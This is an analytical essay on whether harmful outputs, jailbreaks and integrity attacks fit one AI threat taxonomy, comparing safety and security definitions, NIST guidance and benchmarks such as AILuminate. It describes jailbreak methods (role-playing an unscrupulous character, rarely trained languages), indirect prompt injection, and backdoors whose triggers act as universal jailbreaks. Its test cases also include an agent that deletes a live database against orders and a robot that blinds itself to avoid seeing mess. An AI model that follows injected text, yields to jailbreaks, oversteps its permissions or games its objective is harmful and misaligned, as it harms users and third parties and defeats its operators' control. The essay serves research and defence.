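# Whether harmful outputs, jailbreaks and integrity attacks belong in one threat taxonomy for AI systems

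## What a threat taxonomy does, and what is to be classified

A threat to an AI system is a circumstance or event that could cause harm through that system. A threat taxonomy sorts threats into classes by a stated principle, so that people can find, count, report and defend against them. People who design these taxonomies disagree about whether to include harmful outputs, jailbreaks and integrity attacks. Harmful outputs include dangerous advice from a chatbot. In a jailbreak, a user prompts a model into ignoring its restrictions. In an integrity attack, someone corrupts what a system does or learns. Some people put all three in one taxonomy because each ends with an AI system doing harm. Others object that a harmful output may involve no attacker, or that a jailbreak leaves the system itself undamaged.

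People use taxonomies to decide what to test, report, pay for and regulate. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of standard safety tests for models that handle several media, uses a list of content categories such as violence, hate, privacy and scams. Under its rules, a model may direct a user to crisis services but may not supply methods of self-harm. A tester who starts from these categories will write requests for bad content and has no reason to look for tampered training data.

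Reporting duties also depend on definitions. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents § 3552* defines an "incident" as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. The next section lets the Secretary of Homeland Security require federal agencies to report security incidents to a central office. If an agency's chatbot misinforms a citizen, the agency's duty to report it depends on whether bad advice meets that definition.

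Classification also affects which faults companies pay outsiders to find through bug bounties. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that fall short of a security vulnerability, and staff may move a report between this programme and the company's separate security bounty. Google combined its rewards for abuse and security flaws in a single table but left jailbreaks and prompt injections out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The two companies classify these problems differently, and the meanings of "safety" and "security" are themselves disputed.

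### The parties and the triad

Almost every case involves four parties. The developer trains the model and adds safeguards, which are training, filters or rules meant to stop it from producing restricted outputs or taking restricted actions. The deploying company builds the model into a product, often with a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's input. The user interacts with the product. Third parties are everyone else, such as the author of a web page the system reads or a stranger harmed by its output. Any of the four can be an attacker or a victim, and the developer and deploying company are often the same firm.

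Computer security traditionally uses a triad to describe what these parties can lose: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The U.S. Code defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access. All three definitions were written for information, but an AI system needs broader ones because a model can go badly wrong even when nobody has altered a stored file.

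*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an integrity violation by its effect on what the system does. The attacker forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce outputs that suit the attacker. Integrity in this broader sense means that a system performs its intended function, and its data stay correct, free from unauthorised manipulation. An integrity attack is a deliberate act that makes a system depart from its intended function.

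Writers on harmful content use the word "integrity" more loosely. *UniSAFE* classifies forgery and scams under "information integrity". The person at risk there is whoever believes the forgery, and the system that produced it may be working as designed.

### The attacks

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained model, often in a way that a person would not notice, so that the model misreads it. Altered images have led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

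In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, by adding or changing examples in the model's training data. For instance, some publishers distribute training sets as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content.

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model, for example by poisoning its training data. The model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in an image or a particular phrase in a text. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted after later users trained the model further for their own purposes, and even after additional safety training.

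The remaining terms come mostly from work on chatbots. A harmful output is text, images, code or other content from an AI system that harms someone or breaks the provider's content policy, whatever caused it. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, the user might ask the model to play a character without scruples, or write the request in a language that the safety training barely covered. Prompt injection is untrusted text that an AI application treats as instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives through a document, web page or tool rather than from the user. Prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

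"Harmful output" refers to a result, "jailbreak" to something a user does, and "integrity attack" to the property that someone set out to violate, so a single event can fit all three terms. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors whose trigger phrase acts as a universal jailbreak. The attacker corrupts the training data, a user later types the phrase and gets past the safeguards, and the model produces output that they should have blocked.

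### Six test cases

Six simplified cases bring out most of the disagreement.

| Case | What happens | Who sets it off | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | A parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, and the chatbot names too high a dose. | Nobody, on purpose | The user's family |
| Weapon request | A user jailbreaks a model and obtains instructions for a weapon that the developer trained it to withhold. | The user | Third parties, perhaps much later |
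| Hidden instruction | An email assistant reads a web page on which someone has planted a command, and forwards private mail to a stranger. | A third party | The user |
| Planted backdoor | Someone slips poisoned examples into training data, so that the finished model obeys a secret trigger. | A third party | The developer, and everyone who relies on the model |
| Provoked slur | A bored user goads a public chatbot into an insult and posts the screenshot. | The user | The people insulted, and the company's reputation |
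| Deleted database | A coding agent, a model that can run commands by itself, wipes a company's live database after an order to change nothing. | Nobody, on purpose | The company and its customers |

An older definition separates some of these cases. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) defines an attack as a series of steps that an attacker takes to achieve an unauthorised result, meaning one that the system's owner or administrator has not approved. The steps must be intentional, which distinguishes an attack from an accident. By this definition, the wrong dose is not an attack. Neither is the deleted database, although the result was unauthorised, unless the agent itself counts as an attacker. The hidden instruction and the planted backdoor are both attacks. The weapon request is also an attack if the owner has forbidden such answers, but it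 is ordinary use if the owner permits them.

The provoked slur is harder to classify because its place depends largely on what the owner objects to. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* quotes a rule that excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language from the safety bounty. An owner can evidently disapprove of an output and still not count it as a finding.

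### What makes a taxonomy good

Computer-security researchers have argued about classification since the 1970s, when a project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratories sorted operating-system flaws into seven categories. Howard and Longstaff had to make sense of incidents reported between 1989 and 1997 to the CERT Coordination Center, a response team that the US defence research agency set up after a worm spread across the internet in 1988. They wanted organisations to be able to combine and compare their records, and they set out six criteria for a taxonomy.

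Classes should be mutually exclusive, so that no case fits more than one, and exhaustive, so that every case fits somewhere. They should be unambiguous, with precise definitions, and repeatable, so that different people classify the same case the same way. They should also be logical and intuitive enough for others to accept. Finally, the taxonomy should be useful, by which Howard and Longstaff meant that it gives insight into the field.

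Plain lists of terms do badly by these standards. Howard and Longstaff noted of a published list of 24 attack terms that a virus may contain a logic bomb, code that lies dormant until some set event, so one program belongs under two headings. Attackers also combine methods, so a single attack could fit several terms even if the terms themselves did not overlap. And a complete list would be too long to use. "Harmful outputs, jailbreaks and integrity attacks" is a list of this sort, and the backdoor that doubles as a jailbreak belongs under two of its terms.

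Howard and Longstaff also reviewed a shorter scheme, which sorts attacks by result into corruption of information, leakage of information, and denial of service. They accepted that many attacks fit exactly one of these classes, but thought that so few classes gave little insight. The six cases suggest that the classes also overlap and leave gaps, since the deleted database is both corruption and denial, and the wrong dose is none of the three. In Howard and Longstaff's view, longer lists drawn from actual incidents can meet the first four criteria but tend to lack any logic that would persuade other people to adopt them.

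In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) had instead classified each of 50 documented flaws by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it showed. Of the 50, 22 entered during requirements, specification or design and 15 during the writing of source code, though Landwehr and colleagues warned that their sample was not representative. They made the classes under each heading exclusive and exhaustive "where feasible", and admitted that at the finer levels it often was not. Howard and Longstaff still found the taxonomy ambiguous, because it had several classes named "other" and an actual attack could be classified in more than one place.

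But they also held that any taxonomy approximates reality and should be expected to fall short on some criterion. So a single taxonomy of AI threats does not fail just because some case fits two classes. It matters more which criterion the taxonomy doesn't meet and who is worse off as a result.

A taxonomy determines what data people record. Landwehr and colleagues write that it "implicitly embodies a theory of the universe" from which its specimens come. If an analyst's incident form has a field for the attacker's goal but none for accidents, a year of records will yield good figures on planted backdoors but none on accidents such as wrong doses.

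Their own scheme included both malicious and accidental flaws because an organisation needs to see the two together, clearly distinguished, to choose how to respond. If most flaws are accidental, more code review and testing should help. If the serious ones are malicious, the organisation may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers and spend more on penetration testing.

This is only a partial precedent for classifying a chatbot's wrong dosage advice alongside a planted backdoor. Landwehr and colleagues counted something as a security flaw only if it could lead to denial of service or to unauthorised disclosure, destruction or modification of data. Every entry, whatever its origin, therefore threatened confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that confidently names the wrong dose need not threaten any of these.

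A scheme's usefulness also depends on who uses it. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996) begins from biology, where a classification identifies each species uniquely, but it sets practical goals for security, which are to give designers a record from which they can anticipate flaws and to provide descriptions that help people detect them. The *Reference Incident Classification Taxonomy* (2018) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, mentions a scheme meant to help incident-response teams and police cooperate, and notes that security incidents can be classified in different ways. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author of the NIST taxonomy, also stressed communication and collaboration in a post for his employer, Cisco. A police officer who looks at the weapon request wants to know who asked and why, while the engineer who maintains the filter wants to know which wording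 got through. One set of classes is unlikely to serve both equally well.

### Three readings of the question

The claim that harmful outputs, jailbreaks and integrity attacks "belong in one taxonomy" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

They may mean only that one document should list them all. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) is such a document. It presents what it calls a unified taxonomy, which has two parts. The first is a hierarchy of technical threats, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The second lists 25 categories of harmful content that users might enter or systems might generate. The first part is organised by the attacker's purpose and the second by subject matter, so they have little in common as classifications. Chang and colleagues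 justify joining them on the grounds that attackers combine the two areas, for instance by using prompt injection to get past a content filter and extract training data at the same time. That is a good reason for a security team to keep both lists at hand, but it has little bearing on the wrong dose, where nobody combined the two.

A stricter requirement is that a single principle divide everything in the scheme. Program flaws have been classified this way by how they entered the system, with intentional and inadvertent as the first branches. AI threats could be classified by who or what set off the harm, which would cover all six cases but leave out what the harm was. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative models by the attacker's objective. They include misuse enablement, meaning attacks that get round restrictions on a model's use, alongside three objectives adapted from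 the triad. Such a principle must leave out failures without an adversary, and they do exclude these, giving inaccuracy as their example.

The strongest claim is that the three are one kind of thing, so that the same people could handle them by the same methods. Listing them in one document or classifying them by one principle does not establish this. Landwehr and colleagues kept accident and malice in one scheme because they expected the remedies to differ. A hospital could likewise record the wrong dose and the planted backdoor in one register, but send the dosing error to a pharmacist and the backdoor to a security engineer.

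## Two ways to tell AI safety from AI security

The pharmacist and the security engineer roughly stand for two fields, AI safety and AI security. People who want separate taxonomies often rely on the distinction between these fields, which they draw in two ways. Some go by what is at risk, so that safety protects the surroundings from the system and security protects the system from outsiders. Others go by cause, so that safety deals with accidents and security with malice. By either definition, the wrong dose is a safety problem and the planted backdoor is a security problem. But the weapon request is a safety problem by the first definition and a security problem by the second, so people who accept the same facts can still disagree about where jailbreaks belong.

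### By what is at risk

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) distinguishes the two fields by what each tries to protect. Safety work aims to stop a system from harming the world around it, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a chatbot produces toxic or misleading text, or a future AI escapes human control. Security work aims to protect the system from outsiders who would damage or exploit it, so its usual concerns are poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and stolen private records.

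*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) adopts a neater version from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. Zhao concedes that this is not a complete definition, but an analyst can apply it without knowing anyone's motives. Giving a child too much medicine is a safety failure because the child is part of the environment, while corrupting a model's weights is a security failure because the model is the system.

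The analyst has to know where the system ends. In the deleted database case, if the system is the coding agent alone, the database is part of the surroundings and its loss is a safety failure. If the system is the company's whole product, including both agent and database, the system has lost part of itself without an outsider's involvement. Zhao makes a similar point about assurance, the practice of arguing from evidence that people can trust a system. A claim that a system is safe means little until someone states the boundary, the class of risk and the evidence.

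A security failure can also cause a safety failure. In the hidden instruction example, the planted command first subverts the email assistant, and then the user loses private mail. Qi and colleagues describe this kind of chain, in which an adversary compromises some property of the system, the system misbehaves, and someone outside it gets hurt. They treat the start of the chain as a security failure and the end as a safety failure. Zhao gives the example of a cyberattack that makes a medical device deliver an incorrect dose. Safety measures can also weaken security, because attackers can get in through the emergency passwords and remote update channels that engineers add for safety.

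So a single event can count as a safety problem at one moment and a security problem at another. That is awkward for a taxonomy with mutually exclusive classes, but it may suit a team that has to fix each stage of the event.

### By cause

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, base the distinction on intent. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and so preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data is an example of a safety failure. It is a security failure if an attacker uses prompt injection to bypass a model's filters and obtain malicious code.

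They illustrate the difference with a problem from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the formula to the message he receives. If his number differs from hers, he knows that noise has changed something. But the checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can run the same formula on her own version and send a number that matches. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which Eve can't forge because computing it requires a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold.

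Alice wants her message to arrive unaltered in both cases, and only the cause of the alteration differs. A distinction by cause makes the checksum a safety measure, because it guards against noise, and the authentication code a security measure, because it guards against Eve. A distinction by what is at risk makes both of them security measures, because noise and Eve both damage the message from outside. The example therefore supports only the distinction by cause.

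Cause also matters because a defence against accidents may fail against an adversary who knows how it works. Qi and colleagues find the same pattern in language models, where safeguards such as filters and training on human feedback reduce accidental harm but jailbreaks get round them. They think testers should judge these safeguards separately for ordinary use and for deliberate attack, rather than conclude, as some critics do, that they are worthless. They cite Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who found that an image-recognition defence that attackers could bypass still helped models cope with common image corruptions.

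An authentication code also catches noise, so Alice could use it for both purposes and drop the checksum. Developers of AI systems have no equivalent, which limits the comparison with her message. Lin and colleagues note that aggressive training against attacks may make a model less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs, so improving security can reduce safety.

The distinction by cause predates chatbots. Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, applied it to critical computer systems such as railway signalling. Schön separated crime, meaning human action with intent to harm, from hardware failures, environmental disturbances and honest mistakes in design or operation. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) similarly defines security as freedom from adversarial failures, and safety as freedom from accident or losses.

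Many definitions mix the two distinctions. Menon and Vidalis define safety as protection from accidental failures that result in harm, and security as protection of a system from malicious attack. Their definition of security thus requires both a malicious cause and a system at risk. Qi and colleagues likewise mention malicious outsiders in describing security, and Lin and colleagues require an attack on the system's data, algorithms or operations.

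A mixed definition can leave gaps. Suppose a user asks a model with no safeguards for weapon instructions and gets them. The harm is hard to call unintended, because the user intended the outcome, but nobody attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations either. Read strictly, the definitions Lin and colleagues give cover this case under neither safety nor security. They probably did not mean to leave it out, because their list of security concerns for chatbots includes deliberate misuse to produce disinformation or malicious code.

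### Crossing the two distinctions

Engineers in older industries had already run into this confusion. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions of safety and security and built a framework to show how they differ. SEMA is named for the framework's two distinctions, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental. They used it to compare the definitions used in power grids, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

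A simplified grid with four cells is enough for most of the test cases.

| | Nobody meant harm | Someone meant harm |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings suffer | Safety by either distinction. Wrong dose; deleted database, if the database lies outside the system | Safety by what is at risk, security by cause. Weapon request |
| The system suffers | Security by what is at risk, safety by cause. Deleted database, if the database is part of the system | Security by either distinction. Planted backdoor |

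The hidden instruction attack starts in the bottom right cell, when the instruction takes over the assistant, and moves to the top right when the user's mail reaches a stranger. The provoked slur belongs in the top row because the people it insults are outside the system, but its column depends on what the bored user intended.

Security people also deal with accidents, such as the deleted database. A database can lose its integrity, in the U.S. Code's sense, without any malice. Companies keep backups to protect against faulty disks as well as intruders. If security were defined purely by malice, backups against faulty disks would count as a safety measure, but few administrators would call them that.

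Jailbreaks for harmful purposes fall in the top right cell. The weapon request is a safety problem if classified by what is at risk, since it endangers strangers and leaves the model's weights, data and service intact, but a security problem if classified by cause, since a user set out to defeat a safeguard for a harmful end. Axios reported the same split in February 2025 in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. Experts agreed that AI security means protecting models from threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning, but disagreed about what AI safety covers. Some counted jailbreaks under safety, along with deepfakes and biased decisions, whereas Lin and colleagues count jailbreaks under security.

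One solution is to broaden what counts as the system. Qi and colleagues describe critics who questioned whether jailbreaks deserve concern at all, pointing out that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb was naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security perspective, the safeguard is itself a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the advice is useless. They add that studying such failures now prepares people for more powerful models. If they are right, the weapon request also belongs in the bottom right cell and is a security matter under both distinctions. But it moves there only because the safeguard has been added to the list of things worth protecting, not because the facts of the case have changed.

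### Intent as a criterion

The distinction by cause depends on intent, which people can interpret differently. When a user provokes a model into producing a slur, one person may see mischief and another an attack. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the line between adversarial and ordinary use is not always clear, because casual users sometimes try to make a model misbehave out of curiosity or for amusement. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into offensive posts in 2016. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, blamed the same episode on a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

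The bored user intends the insult but may not intend to hurt anyone. The user could still be an attacker under Howard and Longstaff's definition of an attack, which does not require malice, but may not be one under Schön's, which requires intent to harm.

Requiring malice also creates problems for security professionals. A tester who jailbreaks a model to report the flaw means well, so a strict test of malice would exclude her discovery from security. An alternative test is whether the user deliberately tried to get past a safeguard, for whatever reason. That would include the tester, but also a curious student and a novelist who wants a convincing poisoning scene, so "security" would cover much activity that threatens nobody.

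Often nobody can find out what the user wanted. The company that runs a model sees the user's words and perhaps an account history, but a chemist, a novelist and a murderer could all type the same question. Two analysts recording the motive may guess differently, and the classification then fails Howard and Longstaff's test of repeatability. Intent can be just as hard to establish for backdoors. A developer who finds false examples in a training set may never learn whether someone planted them or a program collected an honest mistake from the web.

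Companies may also have a financial interest in the answer. Qi and colleagues explain that in the United States, a company that released a model without safeguards could be liable for resulting harm. If the company had followed best practice and users deliberately bypassed its safeguards, the users' conduct might break the causal link and relieve the company of liability. The law is unsettled, and Qi and colleagues hedge this point heavily. But if they are right, a company whose model has caused harm has a reason to describe the user as an attacker.

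The same output can also result from accident or design. Lin and colleagues contrast a medical model that misclassifies an X-ray because of flaws in the image with one that errs because an attacker poisoned its training data. The first is a safety failure and the second a security failure, although a patient could get the same wrong diagnosis from either. Similarly, the chatbot may have picked up the wrong dose from a carelessly written web page or from one that someone wrote to mislead it.

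In either case the company should correct the answer and warn parents at once, even before it knows which page caused the error. The cause matters more for what the company does next. A careless mistake may be isolated, but someone who planted one false figure may well have planted others, so the company should look for them. The cause is worth recording when investigators find it, but it should not be the first question on an incident form.

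Intent is a much better guide for planning. Lin and colleagues define safety and security as properties of a system, and a developer can test for both before any incident occurs, without guessing what a real user was thinking. The developer checks how the model behaves with ordinary users, and then how it behaves when a tester tries to break it.

### One field inside the other

Some writers treat AI security as a part of AI safety, or the reverse.

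The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, uses safety as the wider term. Its 2025 edition, as quoted by Lin and colleagues, counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. It defines security much more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. By these definitions, the weapon request is a safety problem, even though the user is malicious. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), also treats resistance to adversarial inputs as part of safety.

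Lin and colleagues explain this usage historically. From the mid-2000s, people who worried about AI safety mostly wanted to protect humanity from hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. For that purpose, it made little difference whether the harm came from a design flaw or something else. But not all researchers in the field have used "safety" so broadly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues (2016), concentrated on accidents and treated security as a closely related field.

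Safety engineering provides another argument for the broad usage. Some engineers define an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, whether of life, equipment, a mission or a company's reputation. This definition includes losses caused by malice. An engineer whose job is to prevent train collisions, for example, also has to prevent the ones hackers might cause.

The main objection to using "safety" to cover everything is that people may forget about attackers. Qi and colleagues cite medical devices as an example. American manufacturers already had to manage risks under safety rules, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. This is fairly good evidence that a general duty of safety did not get manufacturers to consider attackers.

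A weaker example is their word count of Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models, which uses "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, never in a discussion of AI security. They conclude that such reports seldom discuss adversarial weaknesses systematically. That may be true, but the count is little evidence for it, because a search for "security" would miss discussions of attacks in a report that uses "safety" as the wider term.

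Some people in the security community instead treat AI safety as part of AI security. Qi and colleagues cite the security researcher Joseph Thacker (2023) as an example. This view has some appeal for a company whose security team already knows how to receive reports, rank them and get faults fixed. The U.S. Code comes close to it by counting violations of acceptable-use policies as security incidents. But the view fits the wrong-dose case badly, because there is no intruder to keep out and perhaps no rule that anyone broke.

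The choice of words can matter for research funding. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme explicitly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries, while DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded that research in a separate programme. A scientist who took "safe" to include security might have prepared a proposal on planted backdoors that was ineligible for the National Science Foundation programme.

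Qi and colleagues also mention Heidy Khlaaf, who in 2023 distinguished between alignment, system safety and security. Alignment concerns whether a model pursues what people want. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot that is supposed to rid a room of mess but instead disables its own vision so that it can't see any. System safety concerns whether the model, software, people and procedures together avoid harm.

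Zhao, following Bloomfield and Rushby, makes a similar contrast between "safe AI" and the safe use of AI. Engineers of high-risk systems should surround a component they cannot explain with monitors, independent guards and simpler parts whose behaviour they can justify, rather than rely on it alone. In the wrong-dose example, an alignment researcher might train the chatbot to admit when it is unsure, while a system-safety engineer might have an ordinary program check every dose against a table before the parent sees it. In the deleted-database example, the researcher would want an agent that obeys the order to change nothing, while the engineer would deny the agent permission to delete anything.

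Khlaaf's distinction is useful because it separates cases that both definitions of safety group together, and shows that different people are needed to work on them. It is less helpful with jailbreaks, because when a model complies with a request for help with a weapon, one could blame its alignment, the lack of a second check on its output, or a security team that did not anticipate the attack.

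### Languages with one word

Some of the confusion comes from translation. Chinese and Russian each have one common word for both safety and security, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*. Qi and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describe how this mattered in efforts to reduce nuclear risks. The United States could often share safety technology with other countries more easily than security technology, because information about security might expose weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators therefore had to specify which they meant, especially in translation.

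Qi and colleagues expect similar trouble over AI. American diplomats might propose an agreement on "AI safety" and take the term to include defence against attackers. Their counterparts, used to separate talks on safety and security in other fields, might be surprised to find security included. This is a prediction, but the nuclear case makes it plausible.

In French, *sécurité* can also mean either safety or security. Schön complained that the word confuses even well-informed audiences. French engineers sometimes clarify it with a second noun, using *sécurité innocuité* for safety and *sécurité confidentialité* for security.

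Zhao, a researcher at Wuhan University, proposes that technical writers in Chinese keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word familiar from phrases about guarding people and institutions, for security. They would explain the new term at first use and leave the official names of laws and standards unchanged. Zhao accepts that Chinese researchers already know the difference, but they have to explain it each time, and forms, databases and course titles do not record it.

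A self-driving car illustrates Zhao's concern. Its makers claim to have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified, but someone points out that an attacker could bypass the check on software updates and change the threshold at which the car's perception software responds. If reviewers call this just an *anquan* problem, they may ask whether the list of hazards was complete but never ask for an analysis of possible attackers or evidence that the update check works. Zhao has no record of a review that went wrong this way, so the example shows a risk but not how common it is. English has separate words, "safety" and "security", but as Lin and colleagues complain, English speakers often use them interchangeably.

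### The renamed institutes

Two governments added to the confusion between AI safety and AI security in 2025. Britain had announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. According to Zhao, the government described national security, criminal misuse and related protective work as central to the new mission.

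Zhao offers the name change as proof that safety and security are different, but it is weak proof because some of the old work seems to have continued under the new name. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, told Axios that some safety-related work in Britain appeared to be continuing, such as preventing models from generating child sexual abuse material.

"Security" in the institute's new name also refers to national security, a meaning that neither distinction captures well. National security means protecting a country and its people, and the weapon request threatens both even though it does not harm the model. Under Qi and colleagues' definitions, preventing that harm is safety work, because the model's surroundings are at risk. They noted in 2024 that the British institute's own definitions of AI safety and AI security were compatible with theirs. If so, the institute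 adopted the name "security" for work that would largely have counted as safety under its earlier definitions.

The Department of Commerce dropped "safety" from the American institute's name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department made it the main point of contact for companies that want to work with the government on testing and standards. It also told the centre to evaluate national security risks, and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

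Before the American change, experts told Axios that a narrow approach might leave out ethical concerns such as bias in automated decisions. Chris Sestito, head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, feared that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship, although it also covers matters such as keeping nuclear secrets out of models. The weapon request fits the stated priorities of both renamed institutes, but the wrong dose does not clearly fit those of either, because it is an accident with no obvious bearing on crime or national security.

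## Harm without an attacker: harmful outputs and agents that overstep

The wrong-dose and deleted-database cases involve no attacker, so some people would keep both out of a threat taxonomy. With chatbots, the dispute is mostly about bad answers. Agents have widened it, because an agent with access to a company's systems can do the kind of damage security teams expect from intruders, even if nobody tells it to.

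### Whether a threat needs an attacker

The argument for requiring an attacker is mostly about method. Security analysts assess a threat by asking who might act, what they can do and what they want. These questions have no sensible answer when a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a drug.

Attackers also make risk harder to estimate. Qi and colleagues explain that engineers with enough accident records can usually estimate how often each kind of accident will recur, although rare events may still surprise them. Records predict attacks less well because attackers keep changing their methods and look for the weakest point. A fault that ordinary users would trigger once in a million times could occur every time if an attacker controls the trigger. A company that ranked all its threats by past frequency would put this fault near the bottom and might never fix it.

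Attackers also respond to defences. An adversary who notices a safeguard may delay the attack or choose another target, which NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for US federal information systems, calls "threat shifting". Accidents do not adapt in this way. If a chatbot's owner adds a table of safe doses, errors about the medicines missing from the table will not become more common in response.

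These are good reasons to analyse attacks and accidents differently, but NIST still counts accidents as threats. Its guide defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, an individual or the nation through an information system, in one of a few listed ways. The source can be someone who means to exploit a weakness, or a situation that may trigger one by accident. NIST names four types of source: hostile attacks, human errors, failures of equipment or software that the organisation controls, and disasters or failures beyond its control. NIST's online glossary cites several other federal publications with much the same definition of *threat source*.

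Different types of sources can cause the same event. In NIST's example, a server can go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Its users lose access in all five cases, and they may not know the cause at first.

NIST scores attacks and accidents within the same assessment, using separate scales and risk tables. For an attack, the analyst considers the adversary's capability, intent and targeting, and estimates how likely someone is to start it. For an accident, the analyst estimates how likely it is to happen. This largely answers the argument from method, because an analyst can ask the extra questions that attacks require without moving accidents to a different document.

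NIST's definition restricts harms much more than causes. It covers only unauthorised access to information, its unauthorised destruction, disclosure or modification, and denial of service. The deleted database qualifies even though there was no attacker, because the agent destroyed information without authority. The wrong dose does not qualify, because although the child counts as a possible victim, nobody broke in, no record changed and the chatbot answered promptly. The harm did not come about in any of the ways the definition lists, so it would be excluded even if someone had meant to hurt the child.

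A taxonomy that includes an output such as a wrong dose needs a broader list of harms. Without some limit, any software fault that could hurt someone would count as a threat. People who work on harmful outputs usually set that limit by listing the kinds of content a system should not produce.

### Harmful outputs and content categories

An output can be harmful whatever caused it, so testers can ignore the cause at first, but they have to agree on which outputs count as harmful.

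AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how well a system resists prompts that testers have designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour in twelve hazard categories. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe how participants from several fields developed its first full version through an open process.

MLCommons sorts the categories into three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. The non-physical hazards are nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. The contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, including advice on health, law, money and elections. Content in this third group may be acceptable in one product but not in another.

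To run the benchmark, a tester sends the system a single prompt from one of the categories and collects a single answer. An automatic evaluator, which MLCommons built from several open safety models, judges the answer. The system then receives a grade from Poor to Excellent.

Three of the six test cases fit this list. The weapon request falls under indiscriminate weapons, the provoked slur under hate if it insults a protected group, and the wrong dose under specialised advice. The other three don't fit because the fault lies outside the text of any one answer. The email assistant in the hidden instruction case may write a polite message while it forwards the user's mail. A model with a planted backdoor gives normal answers until someone enters the trigger, and the coding agent does its damage by running a command.

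Even the wrong dose fits the benchmark only loosely, because the benchmark's prompts try to elicit bad behaviour, whereas the parent asks an honest question and needs a correct number. It is probably easier for an evaluator to recognise medical advice that a chatbot should not have offered than to spot a dose that is twice the correct amount. A hospital that wanted to prevent such errors would need a separate accuracy test, with answers that a pharmacist had checked.

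MLCommons acknowledges some of these limits. It restricts this version of the benchmark to hazards that arise directly from the content of an answer and leaves out those, such as bias, that take a longer exchange to detect. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists separate projects for agents and for jailbreaks, which it places under security.

Content categories also reveal little about how an output was produced. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned grades of "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but every model tested did worse when testers used jailbreak prompts. Instructions for making a weapon would fall into the same hazard category in either test. A developer who learned only that a model had produced them would not know whether to train it to refuse plain requests or to strengthen its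 defences against jailbreaks.

### How context changes the harm

A list of content categories works best if an evaluator can recognise a harmful output by reading it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that this is often impossible, because whether a text does harm depends on facts the model does not have.

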